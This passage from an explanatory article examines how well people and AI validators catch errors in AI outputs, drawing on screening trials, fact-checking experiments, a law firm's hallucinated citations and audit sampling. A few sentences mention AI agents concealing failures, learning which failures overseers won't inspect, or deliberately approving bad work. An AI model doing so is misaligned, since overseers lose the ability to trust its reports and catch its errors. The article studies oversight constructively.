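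If these volunteers were validators, a drop in the error rate from one in ten to one in a hundred would cut *v* from 84% to 70%. The limit on *f* would drop from about 9% to 0.7%, mostly because there would be so few errors to repair. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that *f* itself would also fall. Rarity seems mainly to make people more willing to answer that nothing is there, so they miss more but raise fewer false alarms. A validator who rarely sees an error may therefore introduce few mistakes but also correct few.

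Professionals show the same effect. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported inserting test mammograms into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those mammograms. When radiologists read the same cases in a laboratory session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

This is a reason to distrust the catch rates that experiments produce. Researchers need plenty of errors to get a precise result, so they put in far more than a validator would meet at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with roughly one in 200 in the Swedish trial. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. At the insurer, about one automatic decision in 43 is wrong. At a pace of 1,000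 claims per 40-hour week, a validator checking those decisions would meet a wrong one roughly every hour and 40 minutes, so the assumed catch rate of 60% may be too high.

### Fluent text

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can look at the same image, but the reviewer of a long written analysis may have no similarly quick check. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make this argument about policing. When an older system gives an officer a risk score, the officer adds information the system lacks, such as the circumstances of the case, and decides whether the score makes sense. When a language model writes the assessment, it does the officer's own analytical work. Relins and Birks argue that the officer can't verify the assessment without already knowing the right analysis or working it out, and that an officer who can do that doesn't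 need the model's version.

They add that how well a model writes is a poor guide to how well it reasons. They cite a study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A model's explanation of its answer may also have little to do with how it reached the answer.

The dilemma is overstated, because checking often takes much less time than writing. A lawyer can look up a quotation in a minute, even if the brief that contains it took days to write. The argument is stronger for omissions. An officer who wants to know whether a summary of ten witness statements leaves out something important has to read all ten. Relins and Birks also overrate the older arrangement, in which people oversaw choices between fixed options. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 involved such choices,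 and people did badly at overseeing those too.

Even errors that are easy to check can get through. On 18 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), one of Wall Street's leading law firms, wrote to a bankruptcy judge in New York to apologise for an emergency motion that contained "hallucinations", false material generated by an AI tool, including inaccurate citations. The firm represented liquidators in the case of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner had noticed the errors.

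The firm had rules against this. Before its lawyers can use AI tools, they must complete two training modules, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, wrote that the lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed the policy. The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not AI produced them, but that review missed both the false citations and other errors that seem to have been wholly or partly human.

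The law firm's list of around three dozen corrections fills three pages, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Several corrections concerned passages attributed to real cases that don't seem to contain them. A reviewer who only checked that each case existed would have approved those passages.

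Dietderich doesn't explain in the letter who reviewed the citations, how long they had or whether they knew that AI had been involved, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were biased, hurried or absent-minded. One motion is also too little evidence to estimate a catch rate. But the incident does show that a firm with strong reasons to get its filings right can require a second check and still miss dozens of errors. Once the firm knew that something was wrong, it reread its other filings in the case and found small mistakes that nobody had complained about.

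### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator also keeps the parts of the task the engineers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Because operators seldom do the rest of the work themselves, they lose the skill they will need when the machine fails.

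Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that using AI erodes the attention, judgement and knowledge that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the support for its claims varies.

The best evidence concerns skills that people stop practising. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI became routine, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is large, but it comes from a single before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed in the meantime. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions, but it is unclear how that bears on catching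 errors.

There is better evidence that reviewers use shortcuts. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users treat a confident style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. These failures of review could come from haste or habit as easily as from lost skill.

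Mitchell and colleagues' remaining claims are conjecture. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work too readily and developers use those approvals to train the next version. The training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewers even less careful. Each step is plausible, and developers do train models on human feedback, but nobody they cite has measured the whole loop. They also suggest that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. There is evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, but it doesn't show that they learn what their overseers inspect.

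They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions faster than a person can follow. Repeated requests for approval also cause fatigue. Adapting may therefore be harder, but people may still manage it, and most of the studies are too recent to tell.

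The slogan also conflates using AI to do one's own work with checking work done by AI. The colonoscopy study measured doctors who had done the first. A validator who opens the photographs and the policy for every claim is still practising an adjuster's skills, perhaps more often than before. Bainbridge's irony applies fully to a validator who reads only the AI's summaries, because that person is not practising those skills.

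### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that ineffective review may be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's view that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide it. Green argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it before it goes into service.

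This could happen to the insurer even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose hiring a validator makes its managers comfortable with a cheaper AI, which leaves 40 unflagged errors a week instead of 20. The validator still catches 60% of them, leaving 16, but also makes about 8 correct decisions wrong. The automatic claims now produce 24 wrong letters a week, 4 more than the better AI produced with nobody checking.

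Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that only require a person to be present, and much less to a rule that makes the organisation measure *v* and *f* and withdraw the system if the figures are poor. Green wants something close to the second kind of rule.

### Passive review

Defenders of human review have a good reply to most of this evidence, which is that the typical experiment gives people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. Participants see a finished answer, accept or change it, and never find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies had neglected features that help people learn, such as feedback on outcomes. Studies that gave feedback had somewhat better combined results. When people received both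 feedback and explanations from the AI, the two together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, but when people received explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse than that.

Dividing the work may help too. Of the more than 100 experiments in that meta-analysis, only three gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* of 0.22) but could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work compared more favourably with the better partner than those that didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for multiple comparisons.

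These studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that feedback or a division of labour caused the improvement. The comparisons do fit the other findings, in which people corrected most of the AI's errors when they knew birds well, and the most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false aneurysms. The results are strong evidence against relying on a validator who gets a finished answer, an approve button and two and a half minutes. They are much weaker evidence against a validator who knows the work, examines the evidence and later learns which decisions were wrong, because researchers have seldom tested people under those conditions.

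## How can review be designed to catch more?

An organisation can change what reviewers see, when they see it, how they learn about their mistakes, and who has to agree before a decision changes. Many of these changes affect both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, so one that helps with an unreliable AI can do harm with a reliable one.

### What the reviewer sees

Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing an AI's work to people checking facts. Before giving a verdict on a sentence, the AI searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence and reasons about each claim. The researchers could show or hide any of these parts, as well as the confidence score. They compared ten groups of about 70 people, one of which got no help, on the 280 sentences with low confidence scores.

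Only one kind of help raised accuracy by more than chance could explain. People who saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. People working alone were right 67.3% of the time. (A caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% fits its detailed results.)

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall |
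|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence score. A bonus for accuracy, worth an extra hour's pay for each hour worked, didn't fix this. Another group read two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, perhaps because they had twice as much to read and ignored it.

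These results are only indirect evidence about unflagged errors, because the AI had flagged all 280 sentences and was wrong on 39.5% of them. By calculation from the table, quotations alone lead to fewer mistakes than the fuller display only if the AI is wrong on more than about 26% of cases. Above DeepMind's cut-off, the AI was wrong on 7.6%. If people behaved the same way there, the fuller display would give better overall accuracy but a lower catch rate (45% instead of 64%), so an organisation that cares mainly about missed errors should still prefer the quotations. The real rates would differ, since high-scoring sentences are easier for people as well as for the AI, but Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than quotations at higher scores.

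In a follow-up, 264 people rated low-scoring sentences with the quotations in view, and the researchers took the majority verdict on each. This raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when people had no help. By calculation, about 168 errors remained, about 125 of them in sentences that no person rated.

The quotations stopped helping once people had practice. In a later round, people working alone were right on 74.1% of the low-scoring sentences, and the full display with the confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Since the follow-up was open to people from earlier rounds, practice may account for some of its success. Across all 1,918 sentences in the later round, including the high-scoring ones, people with help did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone.

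An insurer's adjusters are practised, so a better display may help them only a little, and a persuasive one may do more harm than that. The safest screen for the burst-pipe claim would show the policy and all the photographs, but leave out the words "gradual seepage" and the score of 0.98. If the AI chose which photographs to show, it could leave out the one of the split pipe. Reviewing the claim this way would take longer. In DeepMind's experiments, every kind of help slowed people down, and search results without selected quotations slowed them most.

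### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own is a stronger measure. The reviewer then has an opinion to compare with the AI's, and it is harder to approve a claim without reading it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI suggestions. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the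 ones most in need of help.

A later test with professionals found a drawback to having reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower.

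Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at telling when the AI is wrong. That is a poor tradeoff when the AI is very accurate. The insurer has about 41 correct automatic decisions for every wrong one, so to reduce total errors, a measure that raises the wrong-override rate by one percentage point must raise the catch rate by more than 41 points. The tradeoff is much better where a missed error does far more harm than a wrong override.

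The insurer could apply the idea to one question instead of the whole claim. Before opening the AI's decision, the validator would look at the photograph and record whether the stain came from a sudden burst or a slow leak. This takes seconds, and it targets a mistake the AI is known to make. If the validator's answer differed from the AI's, the validator would look again rather than automatically override the AI.

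### Planted errors

Real threats are rare in airport screening, so airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners press a button when they spot a threat, and a message then shows whether the software inserted it. A message also appears if they miss an inserted picture. The airport gets a running estimate of each screener's catch rate, and screeners get feedback that they would almost never get from real bombs.

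There is laboratory evidence that this can counteract the effect of rarity. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, whose earlier experiments showed that people miss rare targets, tested several remedies. Most failed, but people performed better when the search was interrupted by short periods in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The improvement continued when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

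The same experiments suggest that the remedy increases false alarms as well as catches, because it makes people readier to report a target. A false alarm at an airport means that somebody opens a bag, but at the insurer it may mean sending a wrong letter.

Planted errors are hard to replace as a way to measure how many errors a validator misses. Without them, the insurer knows only how many its validator corrected. Suppose it plants 10 wrong decisions a week among the 850, and after ten weeks the validator has caught 60 of the 100. The catch rate is then probably between 50% and 70%. If the validator also corrects an average of 12 real errors a week, there were probably about 20 a week to find, since 12 divided by 0.6 is 20.

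This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise clumsy ones, and an insurer can only plant kinds of error it has thought of. It can make better planted errors from old files in which a customer's complaint exposed a mistake. It also has to remove every planted decision before a letter goes out. Planted errors don't measure the wrong-override rate, so somebody has to recheck a sample of the validator's changes to estimate it.

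### Second readers

Some European breast screening programmes have two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. This roughly doubles the work, although the vast majority of women screened have no cancer (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*).

A second reader's effect depends on who can change the decision. Suppose each of the insurer's validators catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also an adjuster who rechecks the proposed changes accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

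| Arrangement for the 850 automatic decisions | Files read | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Reduction in wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 850 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Two validators, either can change a decision | 1,700 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| One validator, an adjuster rechecks changes | 870 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Two validators, an adjuster rechecks changes | 1,733 | 15 | 3 | 12 |

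Letting either of two validators change a decision doubles the work for no gain, because their wrong overrides add up along with their correct ones. Rechecking only the 20 or so changes a single validator proposes more than doubles that validator's benefit, for about 2% more reading. With that recheck in place, a second validator saves only about three more letters a week and requires some 860 extra readings. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, which would make the second validator even less useful.

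In breast screening programmes, radiologists can similarly refer a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decide together whether to recall the woman for tests.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on combining an AI with second readers comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women. The AI gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the mammograms at each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe who then read them:

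| Mammogram | Share of the group | Radiologists who read it | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group, score 1 to 7 | about 70% | One | No |
| AI group, score 8 or 9 | about 20% | One | Yes |
| AI group, score 10 | about 10% | Two | Yes |
| Comparison group | All | Two | No |

A radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI rated safest. The AI's score determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. This gave a radiologist a chance to catch even a cancer that the AI scored 1, which no human would have seen under escalation-only oversight.

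The trial also had radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's marks before looking again with any marks in view. But they already knew the risk score, and in both groups the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so neither reading was fully independent.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening or within two years of her last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

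| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the AI arrangement would not increase them by more than 20%.

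Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed later during follow-up. Since the researchers assigned women to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been diagnosed after follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer early is valuable, but the trial's sensitivity figures (80.5% of cancers found at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without) probably overstate how much the AI reduced misses.

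MASAI's results don't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. The trial also didn't test screening without radiologists, and Gommers told ScienceBlog, in *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

In a different trial, no person read the lowest-risk scans. According to the abstract reproduced by the French site cancer.fr (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%. Detection and recalls both rose in ordinary digital mammography and stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. Some of the increase in detection may therefore have come from recalling more women.

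Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's reading separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists didn't know the AI's result, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three found 269. The AI's selections alone led to 246, so adding one radiologist, who also read the scans the AI did not flag, led to a modest gain of 15 cancers.

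A second reader is most useful when it misses different things from the first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 of 95 cancers were each missed by at least one human first reader, and the AI missed 8. Four of the 15 showed up only as an asymmetry or an area of increased density, a type the AI never missed. Seven of the AI's 8 misses were visible masses. The numbers are small, and several people read each scan, so this comparison doesn't show that the AI was the better reader.

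Results from one screening service may not carry over to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on about 116,000 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 working sites, it needed a new cut-off because the scans differed from the earlier ones. England has since begun a trial at 30 sites (*England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, The Citizen, 2026).

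### The reviewer's job

Measures that work in an experiment can fail if reviewers come to dislike the job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors soon found the work repetitive, and some doubted that it was part of a tutor's job.

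For about the last three weeks, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface where they could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and message students. The tutors also received comments on their own reviews. Separately, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' criticisms.

The tutors valued the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the page for sharing those conversations. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But they still couldn't tell whether their comments improved the assistant. A better screen could do little about that, because the course had used the comments only once.

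The study measured the tutors' experience, not the errors they caught, so it can't show that happier reviewers catch more. It also found that nobody had settled how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Without an agreed standard, researchers can't calculate a catch rate. The researchers conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but somebody in charge has to choose it.

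One drawback of the filter is that reviewers who choose what interests them will tend to skip dull conversations, where a common error could go unnoticed. An insurer could let its validators choose some of their files and assign the rest at random.

### Can another AI validate?

An AI validator doesn't get bored, and it can read every file for much less than an adjuster costs. DeepMind's fact-checker, for example, was right more often than unaided individuals, who averaged 75.1%. An organisation may also be able to test an AI validator more thoroughly than a person, because it can give the validator thousands of planted errors in an afternoon.

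The main objection is that the second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model repeats errors it learned in training when asked again, and that self-evaluation can reinforce them. They cite research in which models often did worse when asked to correct their own reasoning without outside help, and in which models acting as judges favoured longer answers and their own. The paper relies on other people's studies, but its argument fits the finding by Kaddour and colleagues that three models often made the same predictions and were usually wrong when they did.

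Suppose the insurer adds a second AI that reads the 850 automatic decisions and sends suspicious ones to the adjuster. If it spots half of the errors, unflagged errors fall from 20 a week to 10. But if it learned about water damage from photographs similar to those the first AI learned from, it may miss all 5 burst pipes. This arrangement is also still escalation, because the two AIs decide what the adjuster sees, and an error that both miss goes out in a letter.

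Giving a reviewer more evidence helps more than adding another opinion. DeepMind's fact-checker could search the web, so it did not depend only on what it had learned in training. The insurer's second AI could compare the claim with the plumber's invoice, the water meter and the weather that night. It could also work without seeing the first AI's description of the stain. A model from a different supplier may help as well, though both models may have learned from much the same data.

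People may not add much to a good AI validator. Jain and colleagues summarise research on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. The model did better than individual people, and people working with it did no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues give other reasons for keeping people involved. Human values change, and a capable AI might deliberately approve bad work, in which case a second AI of the same kind would be a poor safeguard.

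### Proofs checked by computer

A validator that doesn't learn from data can check some kinds of work. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and by 2026 AI systems were writing such proofs too.

A formal proof can be far too long for a person to check. Reading a million lines at one line a second would take more than 11 days without sleep. Lean's checker applies a fixed set of logical rules to each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It doesn't use a confidence score, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. A fault in the checker could still let a bad proof through, so people also run separate checkers.

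The checker establishes that the proof proves the stated theorem, but people still have to confirm that this is the theorem they care about. For example, if the theorem is that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a mathematician has to make sure that the formal version defines a prime number correctly and doesn't include the conclusion among its assumptions. If the definition mistakenly included every odd number, the computer would certify a valid proof of a different theorem. But the mathematician has to check only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

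Few tasks let a computer do so much of the checking. In an insurance claim, no formal rule establishes whether a stain came from a burst pipe, but a program can check whether the policy was in force on the date of the damage and whether the payment is within the policy's limit. The validator can then judge the photograph.

In DeepMind's fact-checker, a program confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results before people saw it, so they only had to judge whether the source was reliable and supported the claim. A law firm could check its court filings the same way. Software would compare each quotation with the text of the case and flag any that don't appear there, and a lawyer would decide whether the genuine ones support the argument.

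## How much unflagged output must be checked?

If reviewers don't have time to check every unflagged output, the organisation has to decide which ones they will read and what it can conclude about the rest.

### A budget of 2,000 reviews

Suppose a company's AI writes 10,000 answers a week and its staff can review 2,000. If the AI behaves like DeepMind's fact-checker, which gave low scores to 14.6% of sentences and was wrong about 7.6% of the rest, it flags 1,460 answers. The other 8,540 contain about 650 errors, and after reviewing the flagged answers, the staff have 540 reviews left to look for them.

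If reviewers choose the 540 at random, they read about 6% of the unflagged answers and see about 41 of the 650 errors. With a catch rate of 60%, they correct about 25. To correct half of the 650, they would have to read about 7,100 answers. Reading all 8,540 would correct about 390. Participants in the experiment by Jain and colleagues rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, 2,000 reviews would take two full-time employees a week, and 10,000 would take ten employees a week.

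*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that explains why random review does so little for the answers nobody reads. If a share π of all answers is wrong, people review a share *b*, and the reviewed answers contain a share *R* of the errors, then the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

π × (1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*).

With random selection, *R* equals *b* on average, so the error rate among unreviewed answers stays the same on average. Selecting by DeepMind's scores cut the error rate among the sentences left to the AI from 12.3% to 7.6%. The identity also means that a supplier who quotes both *R* and the error rate among unreviewed answers for the same test has given only one piece of evidence.

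### What a random sample is good for

Checking a random sample corrects few errors, but it lets the company estimate how many there are. If the staff find 25 errors in 540 answers, the observed error rate is 4.6%. The staff will miss some errors, so the company can plant known ones to estimate the share they catch. Dividing 4.6% by that share gives an estimated true error rate of about 7.6%, with a plausible range of 5% to 11%.

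Lawyers use the same method when software sorts documents for a court case. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, describes the "elusion test". Lawyers draw a random sample from the documents they don't plan to read or hand over, to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that relying on this sample alone can exaggerate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already classified. The company should likewise recheck some of its flagged answers, because reviewers get some of those wrong.

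A sample can also reveal a pattern in the errors. Suppose a quarter of the 650 errors are out-of-date prices, and 600 of the unflagged answers quote a price. About 6 of the 25 errors the staff catch will then be wrong prices, which is enough for somebody to notice. If the staff spend the next week's 540 spare reviews on answers that quote prices, they will correct about 87 errors instead of 25. Better still, the company could connect the AI to the current price list. Rare faults are harder to find this way, because a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has a less than even chance of appearing in the sample.

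### What a clean sample proves

People easily read too much into a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out a rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

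The formula assumes that the reviewer never misses an error. If the reviewer catches only 60%, the bound has to be divided by 0.6, and the sample must be larger:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed, perfect reviewer | Clean outputs needed, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 49 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 99 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 498 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The insurer's 850 automatic decisions contain 20 errors. A perfect reviewer who read 24 randomly chosen decisions would find no errors more than half the time.

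*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) shows how this can mislead. The researchers built a tool that extracts details such as doses and visit schedules from clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. To score the tool, they needed reference answers for 23 protocols. A human annotator and two language models each produced a set of answers. GPT-5 then chose among them or wrote its own answer, and gave a confidence score.

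Two experts checked the 40 GPT-5 decisions with the lowest scores and 24 that the researchers had picked at random from the rest. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24 of the others. From these rates, Babaeipour and colleagues estimated that the reference answers were about as accurate as fully manual annotation by two people working independently.

Checking confident decisions at random was sensible, but 24 are too few to support that estimate. The upper bound on the error rate is about 12%, or about 20% if the experts catch only 60% of errors. Both experts read all 24, so if each caught 60% independently, they would catch 84% between them and the bound would be 14%. The results don't even show that GPT-5's confident decisions were better than its doubtful ones. If both groups had the same error rate, all five errors would still fall among the 40 doubtful decisions about 9% of the time.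 This uncertainty affects the study's main result, because the tool's accuracy of 87.8% was measured against these reference answers.

The bound, like the guarantee in selective prediction, applies only to outputs of the kind sampled, so a company that changes its model has to check a new sample.

### Making an audit more precise

Confidence scores can improve an audit even if they are badly calibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, group outputs by score, check a random sample from each group, and weight each result by the size of the group. They simulated this on 8,000 exam questions with known answers, of which GPT-5.5 got 80.5% right. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. With the checks divided equally among the groups, it was off by 4.6. A plain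 random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8, so grouping helps a little if the company divides its checks well and makes the estimate worse if it doesn't.

An AI judge could check far more outputs than people can, but people must first check some answers themselves to estimate how often the judge accepts correct and wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 85% of all answers, the share that is correct is (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 90%. Choi and colleagues paired each of eight models with every other as judge. Using the judge would have required fewer human checks than a direct audit in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of them on questions with images.

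A judge can have high accuracy and still do little to reduce human checking, because when most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be right. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken about four times as many human checks as auditing those answers directly.

### Aiming the checks

To correct more errors with the same number of reviews, the company has to choose outputs that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more harm if they were.

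| What people check | What they can find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any error that the evidence exposes | Errors that hurried reviewers read past |
| A random sample | The overall error rate and common patterns | Most individual errors, and rare faults |
| Outputs that could do most harm | Costly errors of a kind somebody foresaw | Harmful errors in outputs that seemed unimportant |
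| Unusual outputs | Errors in unfamiliar cases | Confident errors in ordinary-looking cases |

Harm is often the easiest of these to judge in advance. Suppose 500 of the company's unflagged answers are about medicine doses, and an error in one does 20 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. If the error rate is the same throughout and the staff read all 500 and 40 others, they still correct about 25 errors. But they prevent about a third of the harm from unflagged errors, compared with about 4% for a random sample.

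Novelty is useful to the extent that unusual cases go wrong more often. If the 540 most unusual answers had an error rate of 20%, the staff would correct about 65 errors. The company couldn't apply that 20% to the other 8,000 answers, though, so it should keep some reviews for a random sample. The record of the work may also help reveal errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found that in 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error.

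In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers should also consider whether they can fix the error. They built a test of 720 answers, half of them wrong, in which only 144 could be reviewed. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking the answers by estimated risk left 60.5% unread, close to the 60% minimum possible with 144 reviews. But the available evidence contained a definite correction for only about 43 of the errors this ranking selected. Ranking by impact and ease of repair as well as risk raised that number to about 102 and reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

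A serious drawback of the second ranking is that it prioritises errors that are easy to repair, such as a wrong figure that a reviewer can replace from a table. It left unread every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, and when Park and colleagues weighted the unread errors by severity, it did worse than ranking by risk alone. Their measure also excludes the benefit of stopping a wrong answer that nobody can correct. For a company that can withhold an answer, severity should probably count for more than ease of repair. No human reviewers took part in the study, and the company's unflagged answers, of which one in 13 is wrong, would be much harder to rank than a set in which half are wrong.

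Another option is to check all unflagged output quickly. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, describes a choice between re-examining 10% of negative slides at normal speed and re-examining every negative or inadequate slide for 60 seconds. The recommendation was the quick check, which was as good as the 10% check at preventing missed cases. At least two laboratories tested the quick check by mixing in slides they knew to be positive.

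The company's 540 spare reviews amount to about 22 hours, or nine seconds for each unflagged answer. That is probably too short for most work, but reviewers who glanced at every answer would need to catch only more than 4% of the errors to find more than they do with the random sample. They would still need to review each suspicious answer in full, which would use up some of the time, and quick looks are a poor way to measure the error rate.

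### How much review does a target require?

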